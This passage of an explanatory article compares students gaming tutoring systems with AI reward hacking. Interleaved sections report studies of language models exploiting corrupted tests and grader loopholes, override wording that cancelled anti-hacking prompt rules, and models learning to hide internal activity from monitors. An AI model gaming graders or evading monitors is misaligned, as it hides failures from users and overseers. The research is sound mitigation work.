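It makes more sense to permit only harmless uses of the bottom-out hint. A teacher could tell students that they may open this last hint as long as they then explain the line it gives or solve a similar problem without help. Students who learn this way would no longer have to feel that they were breaking a rule. But unlike an inoculation prompt, this arrangement changes the task so that copying is no longer enough, and any benefit might come entirely from the extra work.

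The wording of a warning may also matter. The ASSISTments rules flagged many students who may just have been stuck, and a message calling them cheats would have misdescribed what they were doing. Walonoski and Heffernan's careful wording avoided that risk, but they did not test it against a blunter message.

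## Extra exercises on the steps a student gamed

A student who copies an answer misses the practice on that step, and a warning does not replace that practice. In *Adapting to When Students Game an Intelligent Tutoring System*, Baker, Corbett and colleagues (2006) tested a tutor that tried to make up for the missed practice. When a student gamed a step, an animated puppy called Scooter the Tutor looked unhappy or angry, then assigned extra exercises on that step.

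### How Scooter worked

The researchers added Scooter to the scatterplot tutor from the 2004 classroom study. They wanted to make gaming less worthwhile and to help gaming students learn the material they had skipped, while changing as little as possible for everyone else. The system worked in four steps:

1. A gaming detector analyzed the student's actions for signs of harmful gaming, on steps the student did not already know.
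2. As long as the detector found none, Scooter looked happy and occasionally displayed an encouraging message.
3. If the student was gaming but had not yet reached the answer, Scooter looked sad and then increasingly angry, with a message advising the student to work carefully.
4. If the student reached the right answer by gaming, Scooter gave up to three multiple-choice questions about that step. Some covered a concept the step required, and others asked what the step contributed to the whole problem.

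In an ordinary tutor, clicking through to the bottom-out hint takes less effort than working out the step. With Scooter, the same clicks led to more questions, so gaming could create work instead of saving it. A student could still guess the answers, but would see the material again in another form.

Scooter's anger was meant to invoke ordinary social rules. Rodrigo, Baker and colleagues (2012) reasoned in *The Effects of an Interactive Software Agent on Student Affective Dynamics* that a human tutor would become impatient with a student who guessed every number from 1 to 38. Scooter's expression also showed teachers which students had been gaming recently.

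The detector was over 80% accurate at distinguishing students who gamed from those who did not, even with new students and new lessons. About half of its mistakes were false alarms and half were missed cases. Rodrigo's group called the exercises "fail-soft" because a false alarm did little harm. A student flagged by mistake could answer quickly and carry on if they knew the skill, and probably needed the practice if they did not.

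### Results of the 2006 study

The students attended middle schools in the Pittsburgh suburbs and already used Cognitive Tutors in their regular mathematics course. Observers saw 17 of 51 students (33%) game without Scooter and 9 of 51 (18%) game with it. The p-value was 0.07, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance.

Students gained an average of 22 points from pre-test to post-test without Scooter and 25 with it, but the difference was not significant. Scooter was supposed to change little for students who did not game, so an average over all students could obscure a benefit to those who did. The researchers looked separately at the third of students who received the most exercises. These students gained 46 points, compared with 20 for heavy gamers who used the tutor without Scooter.

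The exercises are a more likely cause of that gain than the displays of anger, which had no link to better learning or less gaming. Students who received many exercises did not game less over time either.

Baker, Corbett and Koedinger's *Responding to Problem Behaviors in Cognitive Tutors* described two students from the study, under the names Pat and Chris, to show how someone could keep gaming and still learn. Both began with the same misconception. When making a scatterplot, they chose variables that belonged on a bar graph, pairing a category, such as a brand name, with a quantity. Observers saw each of them gaming 10% of the time.

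| | Pat, without Scooter | Chris, with Scooter |
|---|---|---|
| Times the detector found gaming on choosing variables | 19 | 32 |
| The same, per problem completed | 4.75 | 5.4 |
| Sets of extra exercises on that skill | None | 6 |
| Chose suitable variables on the post-test | No | Yes |

Pat did learn another difficult skill, representing a quantity on an axis, and the detector found no gaming on the steps that used it. Chris kept gaming but still learned to choose variables. Baker and colleagues concluded that it may sometimes be enough for a tutor to reduce the harm from gaming, even if the student keeps doing it. They added that this might not work for a student who gamed almost all the time. The two cases make the explanation plausible, but the researchers picked them from about a hundred students, and many other differences between Pat and Chris could account for the result.

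### Weighing the 46-point gain

Some of the drop in gaming attributed to Scooter could have had other causes, because the condition without Scooter always came first. For example, students could have got used to the software or the observers in the meantime.

The evidence on learning depends on a subgroup that students entered through their own behavior. To receive many exercises, a student had to game and also complete enough problems. Judging from the figures for the two cases, Chris completed about six problems and Pat four. If students who received many exercises generally completed more problems, some of their gain may have come from the extra ordinary practice.

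Regression to the mean could also have contributed. Students with very low pre-test scores have often had some bad luck, so their scores tend to rise on the next test whatever happens in between. Heavy gamers without Scooter should have benefited from this too, but they gained only 20 points, so regression to the mean probably does not explain the whole gap unless the students who received the most exercises had started much lower.

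A fairer test would also run the detector silently for the students without Scooter and record when they would have received exercises. Researchers could then compare the two groups from the moment each student first qualified for an exercise. Later exercises would be harder to compare, because Scooter may affect what students do next and therefore how many more exercises they receive.

### Later studies

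Rodrigo and colleagues tested Scooter at a large public high school in a poor area of Quezon City, in the Philippines. They randomly assigned 64 students to the tutor with Scooter and 62 to the tutor without it. Scores rose from 17% to 61% overall. There was no significant difference between the groups, with a slight trend in favor of the students without Scooter.

Gaming was more common with Scooter, at 18.8% compared with 12.0% without (p = 0.05). The paper reports a very large effect size of 1.86 standard deviations, but that p-value with about 120 students implies one closer to 0.4. Many students said they had gamed to get the extra exercises, which they regarded as help. The designers had assumed that students would want to avoid them.

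These students also liked Scooter. They rated its concern for them at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 6, and on average did not find it irritable. In the American study, the students who received the most interventions liked Scooter least. Scooter's anger did not noticeably upset the Philippine students. In both groups, observers recorded them as bored about 6% of the time and frustrated less than 1% of the time. They may not have seen it as anger. Baker told other researchers that some students enjoyed watching Scooter turn red and deliberately provoked it.

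*Gaming in Middle Schools* (Belmontes, Fontaine and Genato, 2011), an undergraduate project that Baker supervised, tested Scooter with 139 students in Southbridge, Massachusetts, who had never used this kind of software. Students randomly assigned to Scooter improved from 60% to 77%, and the others from 68% to 76%. The difference in gains was not significant (p = 0.30), and the two groups finished almost level, so the project provides little evidence that Scooter helped.

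The three studies disagree about which students gained most:

| Study | Average gain without Scooter | Average gain with Scooter | Third of Scooter students with the largest gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh suburbs | 22 points | 25 points | Most exercises |
| Quezon City | No significant difference between groups | No significant difference between groups | Middle third, with 2 to 4 exercises |
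| Southbridge | 8 points | 17 points | Fewest exercises, 0 or 1 |

In Quezon City, the middle third of students by number of exercises gained 52 points, those with the most exercises gained 36, and those with the fewest gained 31. These differences were not significant. In Southbridge, the students with the fewest exercises led, but their lead was not significant either. The number of exercises had almost no correlation with learning in Quezon City (−0.06). Among Quezon City students without Scooter, those who gamed more tended to have lower post-test scores (−0.45) and, less clearly, smaller gains (−0.23).

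Rodrigo and colleagues found that chance could easily explain the difference between the two correlations with learning gains (p = 0.36), so that contrast is only weak evidence that the exercises removed the harm from gaming. It is still unclear from these studies whether Scooter helps students who game, and the 46-point gain is the only strong result in its favor.

Rodrigo and Beck (2014), in *Understanding Wheel Spinning in the Context of Affective Factors*, reanalyzed data from 116 of the Quezon City students. They found that Scooter had no effect on wheel spinning, in which a student keeps practicing a skill without mastering it. Students who wheel-spun more were more confused and gamed more, but were not more bored. A causal analysis suggested that being stuck led to gaming. If so, some students needed better teaching of the skill, and a few multiple-choice questions may not have been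 enough.

Baker (2016) recalled in *Stupid Tutoring Systems, Intelligent Humans* that Scooter also took him several months to design and program, and that it worked in only a few lessons. He argued that automated responses are brittle, because students adapt faster than the software does and a system may not detect when its response has gone badly wrong. In his retrospective, Baker described Scooter and similar remedies as "active and often disruptive."

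### Why observers counted the gaming

The researchers in the 2006 study used classroom observers to measure gaming, although their detector could have counted it in both conditions. The detector also triggered Scooter's responses, so students had a reason to avoid setting it off. A student might learn which actions made Scooter angry, stop doing those and game in some other way. The detector would then show an improvement even though the student was still gaming. The ASSISTments experiment was open to this error because its researchers judged success with the same rules that triggered the warnings.

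The observations could still be biased, because the observers could presumably see Scooter on the screen and so would have known which students were using it. The post-test was less open to bias, because Scooter did not respond to it and the observers did not grade it by eye.

Baker connects the problem with Campbell's law, under which an indicator becomes less reliable once people act on it. His example is the mastery estimates from Bayesian knowledge tracing. These can predict post-test scores when a tutor calculates them but does not use them to decide when students move on. In a tutor that did use them this way, they stopped predicting the scores. One likely reason is that every student practices until the estimate passes the same threshold, so the final estimates hardly differ even when the students' knowledge does.

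In the Quezon City study, Scooter may have changed what the gaming detector measured. Rodrigo and colleagues appear to have measured gaming with the same detector that triggered Scooter. It was trained on data from students who guessed rapidly to avoid the material, but some students using Scooter guessed to get more of it. Rodrigo's group considered this a harmless form of gaming, but the detector could not distinguish the two purposes. The higher rate could therefore reflect more requests for help, more avoidance, or both.

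A raw count can also mislead when a remedy changes which steps students work on. A group that spends more time on steps almost everyone games will have a higher count, even if its students are no more inclined to game. *Item Response Theory-Based Gaming Detection* describes a measure that adjusts for this, much as a test can adjust for hard questions. Gaming on a step that few others game counts as stronger evidence of a tendency to game. The measure tracked learning better than the original detector in three datasets and showed more accurately how interventions affected gaming. It would not stop students from learning to avoid detection.

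AI developers have the same reason to keep one measure out of training. If the reward depends on a monitor's verdict, a drop in flagged exploits is weak evidence of success. The tests that Zhao and colleagues withheld from their coding agents are better evidence.

Even a held-out test can gradually lose its independence as developers reuse it. Developers who try twenty fixes and keep the one that scores best are selecting partly for luck, and perhaps for weaknesses in the test. They would need a fresh test to learn how well the chosen fix works. A school district that used a single post-test to choose among many versions of a tutor would have the same problem.

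### Correcting a model only when it starts to hack

Scooter intervened only when the detector found gaming. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) tried a similarly targeted approach on an AI model in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They monitored the model's internal activity as it worked and corrected that activity only when it moved too far in a direction associated with reward hacking.

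They used Qwen3.5-27B, an openly available model, and programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests that an honest solution could not pass. To find the direction, they had another AI model, GLM-5, label sentences in records of earlier attempts where Qwen was hacking or explicitly declining to hack. They averaged Qwen's internal activity for each kind of sentence, compared each average with the rest of the same attempt, and calculated how the two resulting patterns differed.

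At each token, a word or part of a word, the model's activity at one layer is a long list of numbers, h. If v is the hacking direction, with length 1, then p = v · h measures how far the activity points that way. The researchers set a threshold, τ, and applied this correction to each token of the model's reasoning:

new h = h − max(0, p − τ)v

With a threshold of 0, a token at p = −2 doesn't change, while a token at p = 3 moves back to 0. The correction is proportional to the excess, so a token just over the threshold hardly changes. Meek's group chose this method, called activation capping, partly because the activity fluctuated sharply before the model hacked, which suggested correcting the peaks.

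They compared capping with a constant push away from hacking at every token, and with a prompt containing rules against reward hacking. Each figure below comes from 60 attempts, two at each of 30 problems. The right-hand column gives results on the original problems, which have correct tests.

| Treatment | Hacked the impossible version | Solved the original version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 75% |
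| Capped at 0 | 10% | 75% |
| Capped at −8 | 3% | 77% |
| Capped at −16 | 0% | 73% |
| Constant push of 2 | 3% | 72% |
| Constant push of 6 | 0% | 77% |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2% | 77% |

All the treatments greatly reduced hacking, and the differences in problems solved are small enough to be due to chance. Lowering the threshold makes capping more effective but less selective, because it corrects more tokens, and the most selective cap left the most hacking. On these problems, Meek and colleagues found no clear practical advantage in correcting the model only when necessary.

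Selectivity may matter more on other tasks. The researchers also tested the methods on 309 written requests, mostly unrelated to programming, where the untreated model hacked 42% of the time. One constant push lowered this to 23% but raised the share of unusable answers from 4% to 11%. A capped version, trained on the same data, lowered hacking only to 34%, with 3% of answers unusable. A constant push in a different direction lowered hacking to 28%, with 1% of answers unusable, so the direction mattered as well as the timing.

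Written rules are much simpler, but a user can contradict them. Most of their benefit disappeared when the researchers added a sentence telling the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that any rule preventing this did not apply. They argued that steering would be more robust, but their comparison did not include a steered model given the same sentence.

The direction may also represent more than hacking. Sentences in which the model declined to hack often came just before it submitted its work, so pushing the model toward them also pushed it toward finishing. This may partly explain why capping at −16 raised honest submissions on the impossible problems from 60% to 85%. GLM-5 both labeled the sentences used to find the direction and judged whether the submissions were honest, so the measure of honesty was not fully independent of the intervention. The corrupted tests provide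 a separate check, since only a solution that uses an exploit can pass them.

Meek and colleagues kept their monitor out of training because other researchers had found that capable models can learn to disguise their internal activity from a monitor. The reason for using observers to evaluate Scooter was similar, but the timing of the risk differs. A student can notice Scooter's response and adapt during the lesson, while a model with fixed parameters learns nothing lasting from a correction.

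For the same reason, the treated model would presumably hack as often as before once developers turned the correction off. Scooter's exercises were meant to teach students knowledge they could use on a post-test without Scooter. The corrected examples that Xiaomi used to train MiMo-V2.6 come closer to this, because they changed the model itself. Steering makes more sense for a model that can already do the work honestly, as Qwen could on most of the original problems. A student who games harmfully does not yet know the skill, so the tutor would still have to teach it after preventing the gaming.

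## Teaching students to seek help well, and rewarding them for it

Blocking an exploit or assigning extra questions does little to teach a student how to use a hint. To teach this directly, Vincent Aleven, Ido Roll, Bruce McLaren and Kenneth Koedinger built the Help Tutor, a program that ran alongside a geometry tutor and advised students when to ask for help, when to try a step alone and when to slow down. The researchers hoped students would keep the better habits once the advice stopped.

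### A model of good help-seeking

Students in the group's earlier research tended to use all of the help or none of it. Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues report in *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning* that students who asked for a hint went on to the bottom-out hint 82% of the time. But Sparks (2011), in *Computer Tutors Prod Students to Ask for Help*, quotes Roll's estimate that only 25% of students request help after an error, while the rest try again. Even after five or six errors, students were more likely to guess again than to ask. Some told the researchers that their parents had taught them not to ask for help.

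The Help Tutor compared each student action with a set of rules for good help-seeking. Under these rules, students should read problems and hints carefully and ask for help when a step is unfamiliar, when they have no clear idea what to do, or when they have made an error and can't see how to fix it. A student who half remembers a theorem should look it up in the tutor's glossary, and one who is lost should ask for a hint about the step.

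The first version of the rules required students to take their time before every attempt. Records of earlier lessons then showed that fast attempts on steps a student already knew were associated with large learning gains, so the researchers changed the rules to allow them. Distinguishing these from other fast attempts is much like distinguishing harmless gaming from harmful gaming.

When a student broke a rule, the Help Tutor displayed a message. A student who kept guessing might read that "this step might be a bit difficult for you" and that a hint could help. One who clicked through hints too fast to read them would see advice to slow down. Weaker students saw a message after fewer errors than stronger students did. The messages did not block students' actions, because the researchers wanted students to decide for themselves how to use help. The program never praised students for seeking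 help well, which Koedinger and colleagues later thought was a mistake.

### Two classroom trials

The group tested the Help Tutor with students in grades 10 and 11 who were already using the Geometry Cognitive Tutor. In each trial, half the students used the standard tutor and the other half used the Help Tutor. In the second trial, the Help Tutor students also watched a video lesson on using help and did short self-assessment exercises, in which they predicted whether they could apply a new theorem, tried it, and compared the result with their prediction.

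| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 58, in urban and suburban classes | 67, at a rural high school |
| Length | Three weeks | Four months |
| Help requests that went straight to the answer, standard tutor | 70% | 60% |
| The same, with the Help Tutor | 48% | 45% |
| Difference in geometry learning | None found | None found |

The percentages come from Sparks, who also reports that students with the Help Tutor spent longer on each hint and more often solved the step before reaching the last one. But Roll, Aleven and colleagues, in *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, found no major change in how carefully students attempted steps. Koedinger and colleagues also found that students with the Help Tutor chose their first action on a new step, before any message could appear, no better. They took this as a sign that students might be complying with the messages without adopting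 the advice.

The second trial better tested whether the change would last. It covered two geometry units a month apart, and the researchers also collected records between the units and afterward, while all students used the standard tutor to review for state exams. In the month after the trial, students who had used the Help Tutor spent an average of 12 seconds on a hint before asking for the next, compared with 8 seconds for the others (p < 0.01). They also stopped at a slightly earlier hint level, 2.2 on average instead of 2.6, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). *Improving students' help-seeking skills using metacognitive feedback in an intelligent tutoring system* (Roll, Aleven and colleagues, 2011) likewise concludes that the improvement lasted for a month without support.

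This is better evidence of lasting change than a drop in errors while the program was running, because students no longer had any messages to avoid. But students could have spent the four extra seconds on a hint either reading it or waiting.

The habit did not carry over to paper tests. Both trials included a test in which some geometry questions came with optional hints, and students from the Help Tutor group used these no better than the others did. The second test also checked whether students could describe good help-seeking, by asking what a student should do in situations such as the tutor rejecting an answer the student thinks is right. The Help Tutor group did better on these questions.

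### Why geometry scores did not rise

In the first trial, the program classified 17% of students' actions as help-seeking errors, and students who made more of these errors learned less (a correlation of −0.42). Roll and colleagues found what they called a "virtual tie" in geometry across the three units they tested, although reducing the errors should have improved learning if the errors had caused students to learn less.

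They considered whether the improvement had been too small to matter, but thought the scores should then at least have leaned in the right direction. This explanation deserves more weight than they gave it. Sparks reports that students in the first trial used hints inappropriately only about 10% less often with the Help Tutor. A rough calculation also suggests that a trial with 60 students can reliably detect only a large difference in test scores, around 0.7 standard deviations, or somewhat less after adjusting for pre-test scores. The trials make a large benefit unlikely, but they could easily have missed a small one.

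Roll and colleagues' next explanation was that students who do not care about geometry both misuse hints and learn less. If so, using hints better would not fix their lack of interest. In 2004, Baker and colleagues had raised the same possibility about gaming.

Students may also have learned little from the hints they did read. The Help Tutor could check how long a hint stayed on the screen, but not what the student did with it. Roll and colleagues noted that interventions that made students reflect on help had often improved learning. (They counted Scooter's extra exercises among these, before the later trials with weaker results.)

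Another experiment with the same geometry tutor supports this explanation. Aleven and Koedinger required students to name the theorem behind every step before they could move on. These students had time for only about half as many steps as students using the standard tutor, yet they did equally well on ordinary problems and better at justifying answers and recognizing problems that gave too little information to solve. Koedinger and colleagues report that students largely ignored requests for explanations in their own words when a version of the tutor gave no feedback on them. Students can just as easily ignore a message asking them to think about a hint.

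The tutor's scoring may also have discouraged students from following the advice. A hint request lowered the mastery estimate as much as a wrong answer did, so a student lost nothing by guessing first. A student who followed the Help Tutor's advice and asked for a hint gave up the chance of a lucky guess. Koedinger and colleagues suggested that students might develop good habits more easily in software where those habits had clearer advantages.

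In interviews, students often agreed with the messages but still disliked receiving them. LearnLab's *Roll help seeking principle* describes the group's 2007 view that the main problem was probably motivation, not a lack of knowledge. In 7 of 12 comparisons, students scored lower on paper questions with hints than on those without, and the researchers thought the students had probably skipped the hints. The researchers also suggested that students preferred an immediate right answer to a later benefit they might never notice. If this is right, a tutor needs to give students a reason to use what they already know about seeking help.

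### Preserving a model's original conduct

AI developers can train a model toward the conduct they want, which resembles teaching. They can also penalize it for moving away from conduct it already has. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this second approach in *The Persona Hierarchy Model* and call it persona-preserving regularization. A persona is the character a model adopts in a given context, and regularization is an added penalty that limits what training can change.

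Their idea was that a language model has a default persona, the helpful assistant that appears when nobody gives it special instructions, and that this persona influences its behavior in other contexts too. They therefore trained the model on programming tasks under one prompt while holding its behavior steady when it had no special prompt. Training minimized this total:

L = L_RL + w · D_KL(new model ‖ original model)

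L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, written so that lower is better. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the new model's word probabilities differ from the original's, and is 0 when they are identical. The researchers calculated it only on answers given without a special prompt, and set the weight w to 0.05. They did not have to identify any exploit in advance to use the penalty.

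Researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming problems with a known loophole. The model could write its own test function, and the grader gave full reward if that function ran without an error, even if it tested nothing. The researchers then checked the answers with proper tests and counted an answer as reward hacking if it used the loophole and the solution was wrong.

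| Training | Correct solutions | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 38.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| With an inoculation prompt | 39.1% | 42.7% |
| With a penalty for any change under the training prompt | 40.7% | 0.0% |
| With persona-preserving regularization | 44.2% | 0.2% |

The researchers tested the models under the same prompt for all of these results. They also trained the models under that prompt, except in the third row, where they used the inoculation prompt. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model hacked even more often, 53.6% of the time, under a prompt that forbade it. The more usual penalty, in the fourth row, also stopped the hacking but prevented most of the improvement in programming. Persona-preserving regularization kept nearly all of that improvement, but accuracy varied by several points between runs,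 so its advantage over the usual penalty is less certain than the drop in hacking.

With both the Help Tutor and this method, conduct improved while performance on the real task stayed about the same. Under ordinary training, about 5% of the model's answers were honest failures, meaning wrong solutions that did not use the loophole. With the new penalty, that share was about 56%. The exploits had hidden the model's failures on problems it could not solve, and removing them did not teach it to solve those problems. The change is still valuable to a user, who can see that the program doesn't work. A student's honest mistake in a tutor is useful too, because it gives a teacher something to correct.

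Qwen3-4B never exploited the loophole before training, so keeping it close to its original behavior was enough. Many students, by contrast, already had the habit of clicking through hints, so a method that preserved their existing behavior would have preserved the gaming. In earlier research by Aleven's group, rapid successive hint requests made up 30% of all student actions.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues also found that the method is much less effective when the training data teaches the bad behavior directly. They trained the same model on examples of reward hacking, under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant." With the penalty, the model still hacked 74% of the time under that prompt. Under other prompts it hacked only 11% of the time, compared with about 70% without the penalty. The method mostly confined the habit to the context in which the model learned it. A student might similarly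 behave well in front of a teacher and game the tutor when alone.

### Progress charts and study tips

If students know how to use help but see little reason to, a tutor can try to make their progress more visible. *Repairing Disengagement With Non-Invasive Interventions* (Arroyo, Ferguson and colleagues, 2007) reported that students became more engaged and learned more when they were shown charts of their progress and tips on studying.

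The timing may have helped. The Help Tutor's messages appeared while students were trying to finish a step, when any advice was another message to dismiss. Arroyo and colleagues showed their charts and tips between problems, when students weren't trying to reach an answer. A chart also gives students information about their own work without implying that they did something wrong.

Students received the charts and the tips together, so the result does not show which of them mattered. They might have worked differently, since a tip can teach a strategy while a chart mainly gives students a reason to use one. A chart of problems solved would also reward copying, so the designer still has to choose a measure that tracks learning.

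### Points and the effort meter

Points are a more direct and immediate incentive, which should suit students who prefer a quick answer to a distant benefit. In 2018, Azevedo, de Morais and Jaques tried game elements such as points to reduce both gaming and help refusal, in which a student avoids help even when stuck. Later researchers cite the study as having had limited success.

A scoring rule that discourages both avoiding help and overusing hints is hard to design. Awarding points for asking for help could encourage students who avoid it to ask, but would also reward students who click through every hint. Deducting points for hints would discourage that clicking, but would give students who already avoid help another reason to keep guessing. Rewarding help only when a student needs it would require the tutor to judge when that is, which the Help Tutor's rules were meant to do.

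*Effect of Gamification on Gamers* extended Vanacore and colleagues' work on withholding help and examined whether game elements improved learning among students who tend to game the tutor. The benefits were inconsistent.

Students can also game a tutor that rewards effort instead of answers. Researchers who proposed an "effort meter" for tutors in 2004 recognized that students might learn to fake effort. A tutor has to infer effort from signs such as the time spent on a step, and a student can produce many of those signs without much work. Someone who wants credit for reading a hint can open it, wait ten seconds without reading it, and click again.

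The Help Tutor relied on similar signs, but it gave students advice rather than a score. If it had also awarded points for good help-seeking, students would have had a reason to fake that behavior. The researchers might then have seen the time students spent on hints rise from 8 to 12 seconds, or well beyond, without knowing whether anyone was reading them.

### Reward shaping

In reinforcement learning, adding points is called reward shaping, and its theory is well developed. Developers often give a program small rewards along the way because it may take a very long time to stumble on a reward that comes only at the end. This can go wrong. In a well-known case from 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and rewarded it for getting closer. They didn't penalize it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward each time it moved back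 toward the goal.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of added reward never changes which policy is best. The designer first gives every state s a number, Φ(s), called its potential, which might represent how close the program is to finishing. When the program moves from state s to state s′, it receives this bonus on top of the ordinary reward:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

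Here γ is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it arrives one step later. The program usually earns a bonus for moving to a state with higher potential and loses about the same amount if it moves back.

To see why the best policy stays the same, add up the discounted bonuses over n steps:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

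Each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they all cancel. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the program started, not on what it did. Every policy's total therefore changes by the same amount, and the policy that was best without the bonuses is still best with them.

Suppose a tutor gives points for solving an equation that takes three lines, and lets students delete a line and enter it again. One rule pays 2 points for every correct line. The other uses a potential of 2 for each correct line on the screen, returning to 0 when the problem is finished, with γ set to 1. A student tries to collect extra points by deleting the first line and retyping it:

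| Action | 2 points per correct line | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the first line | +2 | +2 |
| Delete it | 0 | −2 |
| Enter it again | +2 | +2 |
| Enter the second line | +2 | +2 |
| Enter the last line and finish | +2 | −4 |
| Total | 8 | 0 |

Under the first rule, an honest student earns 6 points and this one earns 8, plus 2 for each further repetition. Under the second rule, both students end with a bonus of 0, however many lines they retype. They still receive whatever the tutor normally gives for finishing the problem.

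The guarantee also means that if a student mainly wants to finish quickly, and copying the bottom-out hint is the quickest way, copying remains the best policy after shaping. Potential-based points can make progress visible sooner and help a learner find a good strategy, but they cannot make a student want to learn. Likewise, if a program earns the most reward by exploiting a faulty grader, that exploit will still earn the most after shaping. Zhao, Wu and colleagues, by contrast, meant their penalty to change which policy scored best.

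A tutor designer who wants to discourage gaming therefore also has to change what the tutor rewards. One way would be to award points only for passing a delayed retest. Shaping could then bring some of that reward forward. The tutor could use the mastery estimate as the potential, give points as the estimate rose, and take them back at the retest, when a correct answer would earn the real reward. A student who raised the estimate by guessing would lose the early points and gain nothing in their place. Under the theorem, this would hold even if the estimate was badly wrong.

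But the theorem assumes that the learner discounts the future at the rate γ built into the bonus. A student who cares much more about today's points than next week's could still prefer to guess now and lose the points later. Roll and colleagues suspected that many students favor the present this strongly when they click through to the answer.

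## Redesigning lessons that invite gaming

Points, advice and extra exercises are meant to change the student and leave the lesson as it is. Baker's group turned to the lesson after finding that it predicted gaming better than the student did. *How Content and Interface Features Influence Student Choices Within the Learning Spaces*, by Baker, Corbett and colleagues, reports that in a middle-school mathematics tutor, differences between 35 lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in gaming, while differences between 240 students accounted for 16%. In an algebra tutor, lessons and students each accounted for 18%, but the prediction from lessons used only 21 lessons, while the one from students used 58 students.

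The lesson matters less in some tutors. *Using latent variable models to make gaming-the-system detection robust to context variations* (Huang, Dang and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2011 study by Muldner and others in which students accounted for 50% of the variation in gaming and individual problems for only 19%.

### Comparing lessons on 79 features

To find out why students gamed some algebra lessons more than others, a team of six listed 79 ways lessons could differ. The team included three tutor designers, a mathematics teacher and a curriculum designer who had never used a Cognitive Tutor. The listed features covered difficulty, quality of hints, ease of use and interest. They included the reading level of the hints and the share of problems that involved a fantasy, such as being a rock star.

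In a study published in 2009, the researchers recorded these features for about 20 lessons. They trained a gaming detector on hand-labeled samples and ran it on about 1.2 million student actions to estimate how often students gamed each lesson.

Because they had far more features than lessons, they used principal component analysis, a method that combines features that tend to occur together. It reduced the list to six factors, of which only one was significantly related to gaming. That factor accounted for 29% of the variance between lessons. Students gamed more in lessons with these features:

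- hints that referred to abstract principles
- toolbar icons whose meaning was not immediately apparent
- the same number standing for two different things in a problem
- hints that did not help students on later steps
- little text beyond the mathematics itself

Two other features improved the prediction. Students gamed more in lessons that did not make clear where to start, and less in lessons on solving equations. Together with the factor, these explained 56% of the variance. Final hints that give the answer are easy to exploit. Lessons with more of them had somewhat more gaming, but the link was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

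Baker, de Carvalho and colleagues also published an *Erratum* correcting the paper's claim that students gamed lessons without story text more than other lessons. In fact, less text went with more gaming only among lessons that had some text. Students gamed lessons with no text less than that trend would predict.

### What "56% of the variance" means

Variance measures how widely numbers spread around their average. Suppose students game four lessons 2, 4, 6 and 8% of the time. The average is 5%, and the squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which average to a variance of 5. Now suppose the first two lessons have clear toolbars and the last two have unclear ones. If we predict 3% for the clear lessons and 7% for the unclear ones, every prediction is off by one point, and the remaining variance is 1. Toolbar clarity therefore "explains" 80% of the variance.

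Even so, a better toolbar might not reduce gaming. The two lessons with unclear toolbars might also teach the hardest topics, and students might game them for that reason. The same problem affects the real features. Hints may be abstract because the mathematics is abstract, and rewriting them would not make the mathematics easier.

The 56% also refers to variation in lesson averages. In the algebra tutor, lessons accounted for only 18% of the variation in how much each student gamed in each lesson. If the two analyses are comparable, the features explain about 56% of that 18%, or about 10% of the total. Huang and colleagues describe the 56% as over five times what any study of individual differences had explained, but those studies tried to explain differences between students, so the percentages are shares of different totals.

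With 79 features and about 21 lessons, some features will also match the pattern of gaming by chance. A rough calculation suggests that if all 79 were unrelated to gaming and to each other, the best one would still typically explain about 30% of the variance, which is as much as the best single predictor, the equation-solving feature, explained. About four would pass the usual test of statistical significance, and three of the actual features passed. Many of the actual features overlap, so these figures are only a guide, but they are a reason to treat the list as a set of hypotheses.

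### The experiment Baker announced

Baker planned to test those hypotheses. In his retrospective, he recalls that a senior colleague quit his thesis committee less than 72 hours before his proposal. The colleague thought gaming had too many causes for Baker to start from the behavior and look for its cause. Baker responded by exploring many explanations first, with the aim of then testing the promising ones in a controlled experiment. He said such an experiment was under way.

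Baker's project plan, *Closing the Loop*, describes an experiment at Hopewell High School in the 2010–11 school year. He chose an algebra lesson on systems of equations that students gamed heavily, and planned to assign students at random to one of three versions:

- the original lesson
- a version with a giant arrow showing where to work next and fewer purely abstract hints
- the same revised version with extra text to make the problems more interesting

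Observers would record gaming, boredom and confusion, and students would take tests before and after the lesson. The third version would also test whether interesting details make it harder for students to apply what they learned to new problems, as other research suggested they might.

The plan lists a dataset from spring 2011, so the lessons apparently took place, but it gives no results. Baker does not seem to have published any, though they would be the most direct test of the 2009 findings.

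Later redesigns mostly aimed to make practice more efficient. Lyu, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating a Data-Driven Redesign Process for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, used records from 103 earlier students to find weaknesses in four units of a middle-school tutor. In a unit on graphs, for instance, some problems required students to read a point that fell between two labeled grid lines. The tutor had treated this as looking up a value, so the researchers made it a separate skill and wrote short exercises for it.

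They tested the redesign with 123 students, who used each version for three class sessions. Chance determined which version came first.

| | Original | Redesigned |
|---|---|---|
| Active time in the tutor | 31.6 minutes | 38.9 minutes |
| Estimated number of skills mastered | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Average test score, before and after | 41%, then 63% | 39%, then 59% |

Students spent more time working but did not learn measurably more. Total mastery was higher because the redesigned version covered five more skills, but average mastery per skill was about the same. Lyu and colleagues note that their test had no questions on reading between grid lines and that students had little time to practice.

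The researchers did not measure gaming. The extra active time is weak evidence of less gaming, because they subtracted only pauses of more than two minutes, so a student clicking rapidly through hints would have counted as active.

### Easier text in word problems

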